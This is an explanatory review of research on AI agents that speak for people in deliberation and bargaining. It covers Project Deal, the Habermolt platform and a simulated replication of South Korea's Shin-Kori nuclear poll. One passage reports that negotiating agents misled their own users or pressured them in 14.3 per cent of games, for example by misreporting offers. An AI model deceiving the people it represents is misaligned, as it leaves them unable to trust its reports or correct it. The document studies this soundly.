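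In bargaining, the choice of model can also affect the outcome, and users may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller than Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 per cent more.

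Aggressive instructions made no significant difference in Project Deal once the researchers accounted for asking prices. This seems to conflict with the influence experiment, possibly because a buyer can walk away from a stubborn seller, whereas the agents in a budget discussion all have to accept the result. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, who also studied a market, found in *Agentic Interactions* that who writes an agent's instructions matters as much as, and often more than, the information or code that agents share. They call the skill involved "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025).

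*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and a system that matches agents with others of similar ability. Matching may suit a market, but it would split up people who are supposed to decide together. The organiser of a deliberation has simpler options, such as giving everyone the same model and limiting message length. Anthis and colleagues also suggest speaking budgets, which would let an agent choose when to speak, up to a fixed number of times. Nobody has tested whether these measures would make influence equal, and a length limit would not stop a user from asking for a stubborn agent.

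### What people leave unsaid

Influence also depends on how much people tell their agents. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people. Each agent begins with a general guess about what people want and moves towards its own person's preference as that person reveals more:

agent's expected position = λ × person's preference + (1 − λ) × general guess

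The weight λ runs from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person weighs the squared distance between that decision and their own preference against the effort of explaining themselves. In the model, a complete explanation takes infinite effort, so nobody gives one.

Suppose the general guess is that 50 per cent of the privacy budget should go to consent. Lena wants 80 per cent and Omar wants 70, and each reveals enough for a λ of 0.5. Their agents' positions are 65 and 60, which average to 62.5, whereas Lena and Omar's own views average to 75. If Omar instead wants 20 per cent, the agents' positions are 65 and 35, which average to 50, the same as Lena and Omar's own views. The errors cancel in this case because Lena and Omar are equally far from the guess, on opposite sides.

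People who broadly agree also have a reason to leave the explaining to each other, while those in conflict reveal more to stop the decision from moving away from them. Agents would therefore do worst for a group that shares an unusual view, because its decision would drift back towards the AI model's defaults. The analysis is purely theoretical, but it identifies a real risk for agents based on only three replies.

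Chen, Huang and Luo also find that agents can leave a group better off overall when direct participation takes enough time and effort, even though the decision usually fits people's preferences less well.

### How 746 people rated their agents

Anthis and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They preregistered the study, which means that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. Each participant tried three processes in random order, on three different topics:

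- Direct discussion. The participant joined a chat with four AI agents playing other people, and the Policy Writer drafted the budget.
- Pluralistic agents. An agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a chat with other agents.
- Single AI. The Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with personas, and wrote the budget on its own.

At the end, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On fairness, which included whether the process was consistent and free of bias, agents scored 0.25 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.30 above. The difference between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.12. People may still see direct discussion as slightly fairer, but probably not much fairer.

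The study's headline claim is that agents recovered 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure depends on which of three measures one uses:

| Measure of satisfaction | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
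| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The 68 per cent comes from a questionnaire with six statements, including that the process was "wonderful" and "pleasant to use". The direct comparison seems a better guide to which process people would choose, because people made it after trying all three. By that measure, agents recovered a little over half of the gap.

The reason people preferred to speak for themselves is unclear. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap. Some comments suggest that control mattered. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Others liked the agent because they had struggled to keep up with the AI in direct discussion.

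Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, found a similar preference for control among 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. After trying different kinds of AI help, 44 per cent preferred an advisor that suggested moves and 19 per cent preferred a delegate that made them. Yet groups earned significantly more only when they had access to delegates, because people often changed or ignored the advisor's good suggestions. Judging by their scores, people were wrong to keep control in the trading game, but a privacy budget has no such score, and people may reasonably value having a say in it for its own sake.

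### Changing minds and staying involved

Participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The difference is statistically significant but small. Participants followed the agents' discussion and answered questions about it after each round, so the result might suggest that people can learn almost as much from watching an agent's discussion as from taking part themselves. An agent saves the most time when its user doesn't watch, but then the user hears no arguments to learn from. The study had no control group that answered the budget question twice without a discussion, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the discussion and how much from people giving slightly different answers each time.

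A single interview might help an agent represent a user, but continued consultation might help more. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, with another model playing the user. Agents earned 7.0 per cent more when they could talk to the user at the start than when they had only a written description of the user's preferences, and 13.7 per cent more when they could consult the user throughout.

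The comparison with a budget discussion is loose, though. Users' involvement brought no significant gain in two of the seven games, and both involved dividing several kinds of item, which resembles splitting a budget more than haggling over a price does. Involvement also had a drawback, because in 14.3 per cent of games agents misled their own users or put unjustified pressure on them, for example by misreporting an offer. Giving users a chance to make corrections, as Habermolt does, helps only if they get an honest account of what happened.

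### One person among four agents

In this study's "direct discussion", each participant was the only human in a group of five, so the rating of 7.6 is little evidence of how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a policy discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. But participants had not tried a human discussion in the study, so they had to guess what one would be like.

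A group with so many AI members may also reach agreement differently. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents together in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members paired up at random and described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more if the two were similar. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the group's final descriptions were, with 1 as the maximum.

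With no agents, consensus reached 0.695. It was 8 per cent higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23 per cent lower when they made up a third and 14.5 per cent lower when they made up half. At three quarters, consensus rose back to 0.725, but the people were moving towards the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups with few agents settled on descriptions of something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with the most agents listed triangles and squares.

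The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less. People were reluctant to adopt sentences they thought came from an AI, but they were also drawn to sentences close to the group's norm. In a group with many agents, these were often the same sentences. Members of the group with the most agents agreed least with its final description, even though they had converged on it.

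This makes the 15.4-point change in direct discussion harder to interpret, because four fifths of the group were agents. Some participants may have moved because of good arguments and others because four agents seemed to agree. The evidence is only suggestive, since describing a shape is very different from setting policy, there was apparently only one group for each share of agents, and the group with the most agents had just six humans. All the agents in a group also used the same model, from the now old Qwen2.5 family. When the researchers replaced it with a weaker version in a group that was one-third agents, consensus rose back to 0.725, so the shares at which agents help or disrupt a group are unlikely to be fixed. Chen, Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the share of agents low in deliberation, because people should still decide what the group agrees on.

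### Technical and confidential subjects

Anthis and colleagues see agents as most useful in discussions that ordinary people cannot join because the discussions require technical training or depend on information that companies or governments cannot readily share. Specialists already write much AI safety policy among themselves, with help from AI, so the alternative to an agent may be no public input. The study did not test either case, since the researchers worded all six topics for people without much technical knowledge and the discussions involved no secrets.

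The case for using agents on technical subjects is fairly strong. A person can want AI developers to be accountable for bioweapons without knowing how laboratories screen orders for DNA, and an agent could work out which screening rule fits that wish. Participants were more excited about this use than about having an agent argue better than they could or contribute to more policies. But several rules might fit "accountability" equally well, and the agent's choice would then depend more on the model's assumptions than on the interview. The agent could explain its choice afterwards in plain language, though checking it would take some of the time the agent was meant to save.

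Agents are harder to use when the subject is confidential. If an agent changes its position because of secret information, it cannot tell the person it represents why, and that person cannot judge whether they would have been persuaded too. The organisation that holds the secret might also run the agents and decide what they see. Legislative committees that hear classified evidence raise a similar problem, but their members use their own judgment and voters can remove them. An independent auditor with access to the secrets could compare what the agents argued with what people said in their interviews. People would then have to trust the auditor, since they could not check the agents' reasons themselves.

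## Habermolt: agents that take part while their users are away

On Habermolt, a public web platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, a user's agent joins discussions without waiting to hear from the user. It keeps a memory that it can use in any discussion, and the user can correct anything it writes. The agents that Anthis and colleagues tested, by contrast, needed a new interview for each topic, and the people they spoke for could not correct them.

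By the time of the report, the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. No official decisions depended on the results. Low and colleagues listed "whether democracy was a mistake" among the topics at launch, and suggested that groups of friends use private deliberations to decide where to go for dinner.

### The interview, the memory and the timer

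The agent first learns about its user by chatting with them. Its instructions are to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful about the user's values. Its memory is a single free-text document that the user can read and edit.

The agent's choice of questions can affect the views it records. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for children under 15. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

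Users can send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them about the topic first. They can also set a timer, which the platform calls a heartbeat. Each time it goes off, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory of the user sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting the user, who may not know the deliberation exists. People who already run a personal agent on OpenClaw, separate software that can use a different language model, can connect that agent instead.

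Agents on Habermolt can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose a consensus statement if they think an important position is missing. Each agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The Habermas Machine uses the same method but has people, not agents, rank the final candidates. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could influence the result by entering several agents or by pushing one towards a more extreme position.

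Deliberations have no rounds and stay open until their creator closes them, so new statements can arrive after many agents have submitted their rankings. Because the Schulze method needs complete rankings, the platform inserts each new statement at the median rank in each existing ranking. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, which agents can adjust at a later heartbeat.

The rule seems reasonable for a statement that an agent hasn't considered, but it can produce a consensus statement that most agents have never ranked. Suppose 20 agents have ranked four statements. The most popular, A, is in the top two for 14 of them. A new statement, E, enters all 20 rankings between second and third place, which puts it below A in 14 rankings and above A in six. Ten more agents then join and rank E first. E now beats A by 16 to 14, and beats the other statements by at least that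 margin, although 20 of the 30 agents have never ranked it. Agents could fix this by adjusting their rankings later, but Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that the agents didn't do so.

### Opinions that sound alike

To see whether agents expressed their users' views or the model's defaults, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that a text encoder produces for two passages. The score is close to 1 for passages with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

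| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues note that all but one of the agents had a substantial memory, but they counted anything over 200 characters, or about 35 words, as substantial. A memory that short may well include nothing about AI governance. The agents had instructions to admit when the memory gave no clear signal, but the repeated opening suggests that some wrote a generic opinion anyway. Their instructions may also have made the opinions more alike in form, because every agent had to state a position in its first sentence and avoid words such as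 "however".

Answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so an average similarity of 0.745 is less high than it sounds. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to open-ended requests, and concluded that the models were converging on similar ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas.

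By that standard, Habermolt's autonomous opinions could still differ a good deal in substance. The comparison is rough because scores depend on the encoder and the question. A better baseline would be opinions that people wrote themselves on the same Habermolt questions.

The agents hosted elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were no more varied. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the uniformity is not specific to one model. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, but the same doubt about what the scores mean applies here.

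Opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more similar, not less, to the others in the same deliberation, with a correlation of 0.15. Low and colleagues caution that this may be because users with long profiles are a narrower group of people.

Another possibility is that models don't use much of the information they are given about a person. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented profiles, each with 26 attributes, and had them answer a personality questionnaire. For most models, the answers formed tighter clusters than those of 2,058 real people. The models tended to use the most stereotypical attributes and discard the rest, and adding more profiles didn't fill the gaps. Still, the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used made simulations more individual, so a memory's content may matter more than its length.

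The opinions that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, but there were only 33 of them. Three opinions from each of 11 deliberations would give just 33 pairs to average, while 33 opinions from a single deliberation would give 528 pairs, all on one topic.

Users chose when to take part directly, and may have done so on subjects where they had strong or unusual views. People with such views would probably have produced more varied opinions under any method. The makeup of the user population alone might therefore explain a marked gap between the two kinds of opinion. Low and colleagues argue that it cannot, which would be right if they had assigned people to interviews at random.

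Varied opinions can also misrepresent users. An agent might turn a passing remark from an interview into a distinctive position that the user doesn't hold. To test whether interviews make agents more faithful, researchers could have each agent write one opinion from memory and another after an interview, then ask the user which is closer to their view. The 33 opinions are a good reason to run this test but weak evidence of its likely result.

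### Statements to recognise and statements to use

A consensus statement is most useful if agents recognise it as representing their users and an official could act on it. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. In some of these methods, a single model read all the opinions and wrote one statement, while in others a model wrote several candidates for the agents to rank.

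Two small language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For representativeness, they read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether a method's statement suited that agent better than a baseline statement written by a single model. For actionability, they scored statements from 1 to 5. For example, "We must prioritise ethical AI" would score 1, while a rule requiring AI providers to publish documentation within 30 days of a release, with yearly independent audits, would score 4.

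| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, counted with a Bradley–Terry model | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Single model, baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 varied candidates, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

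Low and colleagues conclude that making statements representative conflicts with making them actionable. A statement that names an institution or a deadline takes a position that some agents will reject, while one that stays close to what everybody shares tends to be general. Habermolt's winning statements were the most representative but fairly vague, even though the agents had instructions to write actionable statements and rank vague ones low. Low and Duys liken the process to a popularity contest, which favours bland statements that nobody objects to.

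The size of the conflict depends heavily on which model is the judge. In GPT's ratings, telling a single model to be specific made its statement much less representative than Habermolt's. In Claude's ratings, the specific statement was almost as representative as Habermolt's, at 87 per cent against 93, and scored nearly twice as high on actionability. An organiser who trusted Claude's ratings would have little reason to choose Habermolt's statement on these two measures.

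Neither judge is a good substitute for the users. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that general-purpose models agreed only weakly with people in its tests, and generally even less when they compared two summaries, as Habermolt's judges did. The judges also relied on the agents' profiles and opinions, so if an agent had misunderstood its user, a judge could correctly find that a statement suited the agent and still be wrong about the user.

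Evidence from human votes suggests that vague statements are not especially good at winning people over. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a policy as ambiguous if people disagree about how it applies to specific cases. If x is the average judgment on whether the policy allows a case, from 0 for no to 1 for yes, then:

disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

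This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. If three of ten people clearly say yes and the others clearly say no, it is 0.84. The policy's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its support across opposing groups in four Polis conversations. They also studied statements from the Habermas Machine in groups whose members had initially disagreed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened support in these groups without winning over opponents. Participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, while the share who disagreed changed little.

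These ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, and in a test on 20 university speech policies, such scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from human raters. A statement can also be clear about which cases it covers without naming who should act. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a specific statement must lose support.

Low and colleagues suggest asking a model to make the winning statement more specific. This could work, but the model would have to choose details such as a deadline or the responsible body itself, so the agents would need to rank the new version. Ideally, some users would read it too.

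### Eight users out of 91

Users can edit, rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has contributed, and the platform recalculates the result immediately. But only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt had revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each opinion right and has written 15 of them, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so more than half of users would have at least one error to correct. Agents may be much less accurate than this. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that when 30 Stanford students trained personal agents in class, the agents matched the students' votes on shareholder proposals only 62 per cent of the time.

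Another possible explanation is that users know their agent is active but decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. Low and Duys favour this explanation and say that nobody bothers to check an agent if the outcome won't change anything. Raising the stakes might bring people back, but it would also make each uncorrected mistake more harmful.

Users may also be unaware that their agent has joined a deliberation or misrepresented them. Because she was watching a simulated legislature live, a Stanford student in a later class saw her agent vote against every one of her preferences, but the rules didn't let her intervene. Habermolt users have full power to intervene but usually don't know when they have a reason to.

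To tell these explanations apart, the organisers could show users a random sample of their agents' opinions and ask whether they had seen them and whether they agreed. Their agreement would still be imperfect evidence. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election, then asked them to explain their views. The participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

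Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they missed the change, and, unlike in Sweden, their voting intentions did not shift. People may therefore keep some sense of their original view after accepting a false version of it, but clicking "approve" does not reveal this.

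Low and colleagues recorded only 12 cases in which users told their agent what was wrong with an opinion. About half came after an email that pointed users to risky contributions, so they are not typical of unprompted behaviour. Several users wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" instead of "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second position. The agents' instructions probably encouraged both problems, because they banned hedging and presenting both sides. One user couldn't understand the agent's expert prose.

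In nine of the 12 cases, the user saved a new version, though two of these involved substantial rewriting by hand. In the other three, the user gave up. One of these users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government.

Most corrections also updated the agent's memory and so affected its future opinions, but they did not change what the agent had already said in similar deliberations. A user whose agent had made the same mistake in 40 places would have to find and fix each one, and this work grows as the agent becomes more active.

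### Thirty-three hours of checking

Delegation saves users most of the time they would spend speaking, but the time needed for checking still grows with each action the agent takes. At two minutes per action, checking 1,000 actions takes about 33 hours. A single deliberation can involve an opinion, a ranking and a proposed statement, so an agent could reach 1,000 actions in fewer than 400 deliberations. Two minutes is enough to read a short opinion, but not to read all the other opinions and judge whether the ranking makes sense.

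This still takes less time than taking part directly, but a person who delegates so they can join hundreds of deliberations probably doesn't have 33 hours for them.

Checking a random sample is much quicker. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions misrepresent the user. Checking 30 at random takes an hour and will reveal about three mistakes. That tells the user roughly how far to trust the agent, but it leaves about 97 mistakes undetected.

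### Warnings, better memory and a question for the user

Habermolt uses a language model to score each action the user has not reviewed for the risk that it misrepresents them. A weekly email highlights the action with the highest score, to direct the user's limited attention to where a mistake is most likely. If similar scoring picked out 100 of the 1,000 actions and 60 of those were mistakes, the user could find all 60 in three hours and twenty minutes, whereas checking 100 at random would find only about ten.

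However, the model compares each action with the agent's stored memory, not with what the user thinks. One user edited an opinion from "always expose" to "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security. If the memory had left out those exceptions, the original opinion would have matched it and received a low risk score. The system can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but it will tend to miss mistakes in the memory, which are the ones an agent is most likely to repeat.

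The email also comes too late to prevent anything. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that watching the agent and reacting afterwards tired the students and did not stop it from sending an unauthorised email, which nearly all of them regretted. It recommends letting users set limits in advance and warning them before the agent crosses one. A Habermolt user might let an agent speak freely about parks but require approval for anything about policing. This would focus the user's checking on the subjects they care about, but an agent with many limits would keep interrupting its user and lose much of the benefit of the timer.

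Low and colleagues also want to replace the free-text memory with separate entries, each linked to the contributions it has influenced. If one faulty entry had affected 40 opinions, the platform could find them all and have the agent rewrite them. The user might then spend two minutes on the entry instead of 80 minutes on the opinions. Of the proposed remedies, this one would reduce the work of checking the most, because it corrects repeated mistakes at their source.

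It would still depend on users looking at the entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that they had explicitly requested just under 5 per cent of 7,051 memory updates. The system had added the rest on its own. This suggests that most people leave the upkeep of a memory to the software, though it doesn't mean that the entries were wrong.

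Some opinions may also come from the model's defaults rather than from a faulty entry. Separate entries could help here too, because the platform could hold back any opinion that no entry supported and ask the user a question. Low and Duys want agents to recognise when they are guessing, and this check would not rely on the agent's own judgment of whether it knows enough.

The simplest proposal is to ask users who revise an opinion whether the agent got it wrong or they changed their mind. If the agent was wrong, earlier opinions based on the same memory probably need correcting too. If the user's view has changed, those opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them, and the user may want to update only the ones in deliberations that are still open. The answers would also give researchers some evidence about whether people change their minds after reading what the agents agreed on.

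But the Swedish experiment suggests that people may not know the answer. A user might accept the agent's mistake as a view they have always held, or be persuaded by a winning statement and wrongly conclude that the agent had misquoted them. Habermolt could make the question easier to answer by showing the user's own words from the interview next to the agent's opinion. If the agent wrote the opinion without a topic interview, there may be no such words to show.

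## The Shin-Kori test: a simulated deliberative poll against the real one

Unlike Habermolt's users, the people a simulation represents cannot correct its mistakes, so the main safeguard is to compare it with what a real public thinks and does. South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on nuclear power allows an unusually close comparison, because its organisers surveyed people at several stages and released individual records from the first survey.

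### Two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already 28.8 per cent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion). The government suspended construction in July and put the question to a panel of citizens. Moon promised to follow the panel's decision "no matter what", according to Jung's *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (2017).

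Participedia, an online database of public participation, describes the process. The organisers surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part, and drew 500 of these by lot, balancing the group by gender, age and initial opinion. Over the next month the panel received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 online lectures. Each side wrote its own chapter of the sourcebook, and half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. In October the panel met for three days. Each of the four sessions had presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions for the two sides. Many participants found the discussions too short. An hour gives ten people six minutes each, and the groups spent part of the hour agreeing on their questions.

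Of the 471 people who voted at the end, 59.5 per cent wanted to resume construction. But 53.2 per cent wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, interprets this as a practical compromise by people who favoured less nuclear power but did not think the country could switch to renewable energy immediately. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed.

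Among panel members who had chosen a side, the share for resuming was 57.0 per cent in the first survey, 59.3 per cent after the sourcebook and lectures, and 59.2 per cent after the three-day meeting. The official figure was 59.5 per cent, with nobody left undecided. The survey shares miss most of the movement because they leave out undecided members, who fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel at first to 3.3 per cent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. Much of this happened during the meeting. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided people before it and about 13 after.

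### Personas that answer alike

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Chaemin Jang and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, simulated the poll. They first tested whether persona agents could reproduce ordinary survey results, because the simulation is unlikely to match the real poll's outcome if the agents' initial opinions differ from the public's.

They used 640 invented Korean profiles, each with a short life story, evenly spread across combinations of sex, age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on eight policy questions from national surveys. The main model was GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI. These are four of the questions:

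| Share choosing the first option | Personas | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, or higher parental leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Adapting to floods and heat waves, or moving to renewable energy | 97% | 70% |
| Tax breaks for families, or cash support | 11% | 56% |
| Stronger environmental penalties, or voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |

Across all eight questions, the personas were off by an average of 31 percentage points. Koreans were fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, so guessing 50 per cent every time would have given an average error of only about 9 points.

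The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons, such as whether men or women were more likely to choose the first option. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 cases, reversed it in 51 and tied in the other 10, which is no better than chance. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the age group least likely to favour stronger environmental penalties (32 per cent), but in the survey, people of that age favoured them slightly more than people under 30 did.

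Personas with the same demographic characteristics were far too similar. On three environmental questions with their original eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for two matching personas. A group of these personas therefore has less to discuss than a group of real people, even if its demographic mix matches the population's.

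Adding detail to the profiles helped only up to a point. The model was off by 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the life story. Unlike the interviews that Park and colleagues used, an invented life story contains no evidence of what any real person thinks.

The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points, and none matched the direction of group differences in more than half of the comparisons. Language doesn't seem to be the main problem, since GPT-6 Sol was off by 33 points when it answered in English as 256 American personas.

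### Agents that never hear one another

Jang and colleagues put six agents in each simulated debate, three on each side of a question according to their own survey answers. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, in two to four sentences, after reading everything said so far. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent to choose a side again, without reminding it of its earlier choices.

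The transcripts looked like deliberation. Agents gave reasons, responded to one another and often changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. (On the eighth, too few personas held the minority view to form a balanced room.)

To test whether the agents had persuaded one another, the researchers ran the same rooms again as "sealed monologues", in which each agent could see only its own earlier turns. If a room of six moves from an even split to unanimity in both the debate and the monologues, the change cannot have required the other agents' arguments.

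Debates and monologues usually led to nearly the same final choices. On education and childcare, an average of 5.55 of the six agents chose the first option after a debate, and 5.80 after monologues. On economic support for families, the average was 0.05 in both. In five of the six models, the average difference was reliably less than half an agent per room. Asking the agents again without having them speak changed some answers but left the rooms close to evenly split. Writing the arguments therefore seems to have shifted the agents' choices, whether or not another agent read them.

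The starting opinions also often had little effect. In one extreme case, rooms where all six GPT-6 Luna agents started on one side of the education and childcare question ended with all six on the other. On most questions, GPT-6 Sol's rooms moved towards the side that most of its personas had chosen in the survey, which often did not reflect what Koreans thought.

The other agents did have some effect. For GPT-6 Sol, final counts differed between a debate and its matching monologues by 0.32 agents more than they differed between two runs of the same monologues. The effect was largest on environmental penalties, the only question that had really divided GPT-6 Sol's personas. But these differences mostly cancelled out across rooms. Given the control, a change of position in a transcript cannot be treated as evidence that discussion caused it. The control does not show that the agents changed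 sides for bad reasons, since people can also change their minds by thinking alone.

### One line that stops agents changing their minds

Adding one line to the first-round prompt, stating which side the agent supported, had a much larger effect than the presence of other agents. It reduced the share of agents that changed sides from about half to between 0 per cent (GPT-6 Sol) and 15 per cent, depending on the model.

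The line seems to have its effect through what the agent then writes. In another test, GPT-6 Sol agents argued an assigned side in an opening statement, and none abandoned that side. When the researchers hid the agents' own statements before asking them to choose again, 47 per cent switched sides. Hiding statements by another agent on the same side made no difference.

An organiser could therefore add or remove a single line to produce a simulated public that is easily persuaded or one that never changes its mind. Neither version shows how persuadable real people are. Jang and colleagues do not know why the line has this effect. The agents may be trying to stay consistent, or may read the line as an instruction to defend that side.

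Readers also can't tell from the quality of the discussion which version they are reading. Two other models scored the debates on standard measures of deliberation. Rooms where nobody changed sides scored about the same for justification as rooms where 47 per cent did (1.98 against 1.94 out of 3), and much higher for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2). The justification scores are shaky, because even two human raters agreed only weakly on them, but the raters agreed fairly well on respect.

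### The simulated reactor panel

For the poll itself, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of real respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They gave each agent its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not what the person had said about the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six.

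| Share for resuming, among those who chose a side | First survey | After reading | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
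| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The models started up to 32 points away from the real panel, some above it and some below. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended continuing it. Consulting all six models instead of one would have made a government more confident in the wrong recommendation, because they all agreed.

Reading pushed five of the six models towards halting, while the real panel moved slightly towards resuming. The reading material may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the summaries, at about 340 Korean characters each, and there is no data on how real people react to them. Discussion then moved the agents by up to 18 points, while the real panel's share hardly changed. Monologues again gave similar results, within 9 points of the debates.

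The agents did no better when Jang and colleagues allowed them to be undecided. Between 11 and 67 per cent of agents started undecided, depending on the model, compared with 35.8 per cent of the panel. After the debate, 0 to 27 per cent were undecided, compared with 3.3 per cent of the panel. The agents' final split between resuming, halting and undecided differed from the panel's by 13 to 29 points in total variation distance. Two random samples of the same public would typically differ by about 3 points.

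The agents were much better than the survey personas at predicting the direction of differences between groups. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models correctly predicted which was more favourable to resuming construction in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This may be because the agents were given their person's party, and attitudes to the reactors differed by party. But the models' estimates for each group were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

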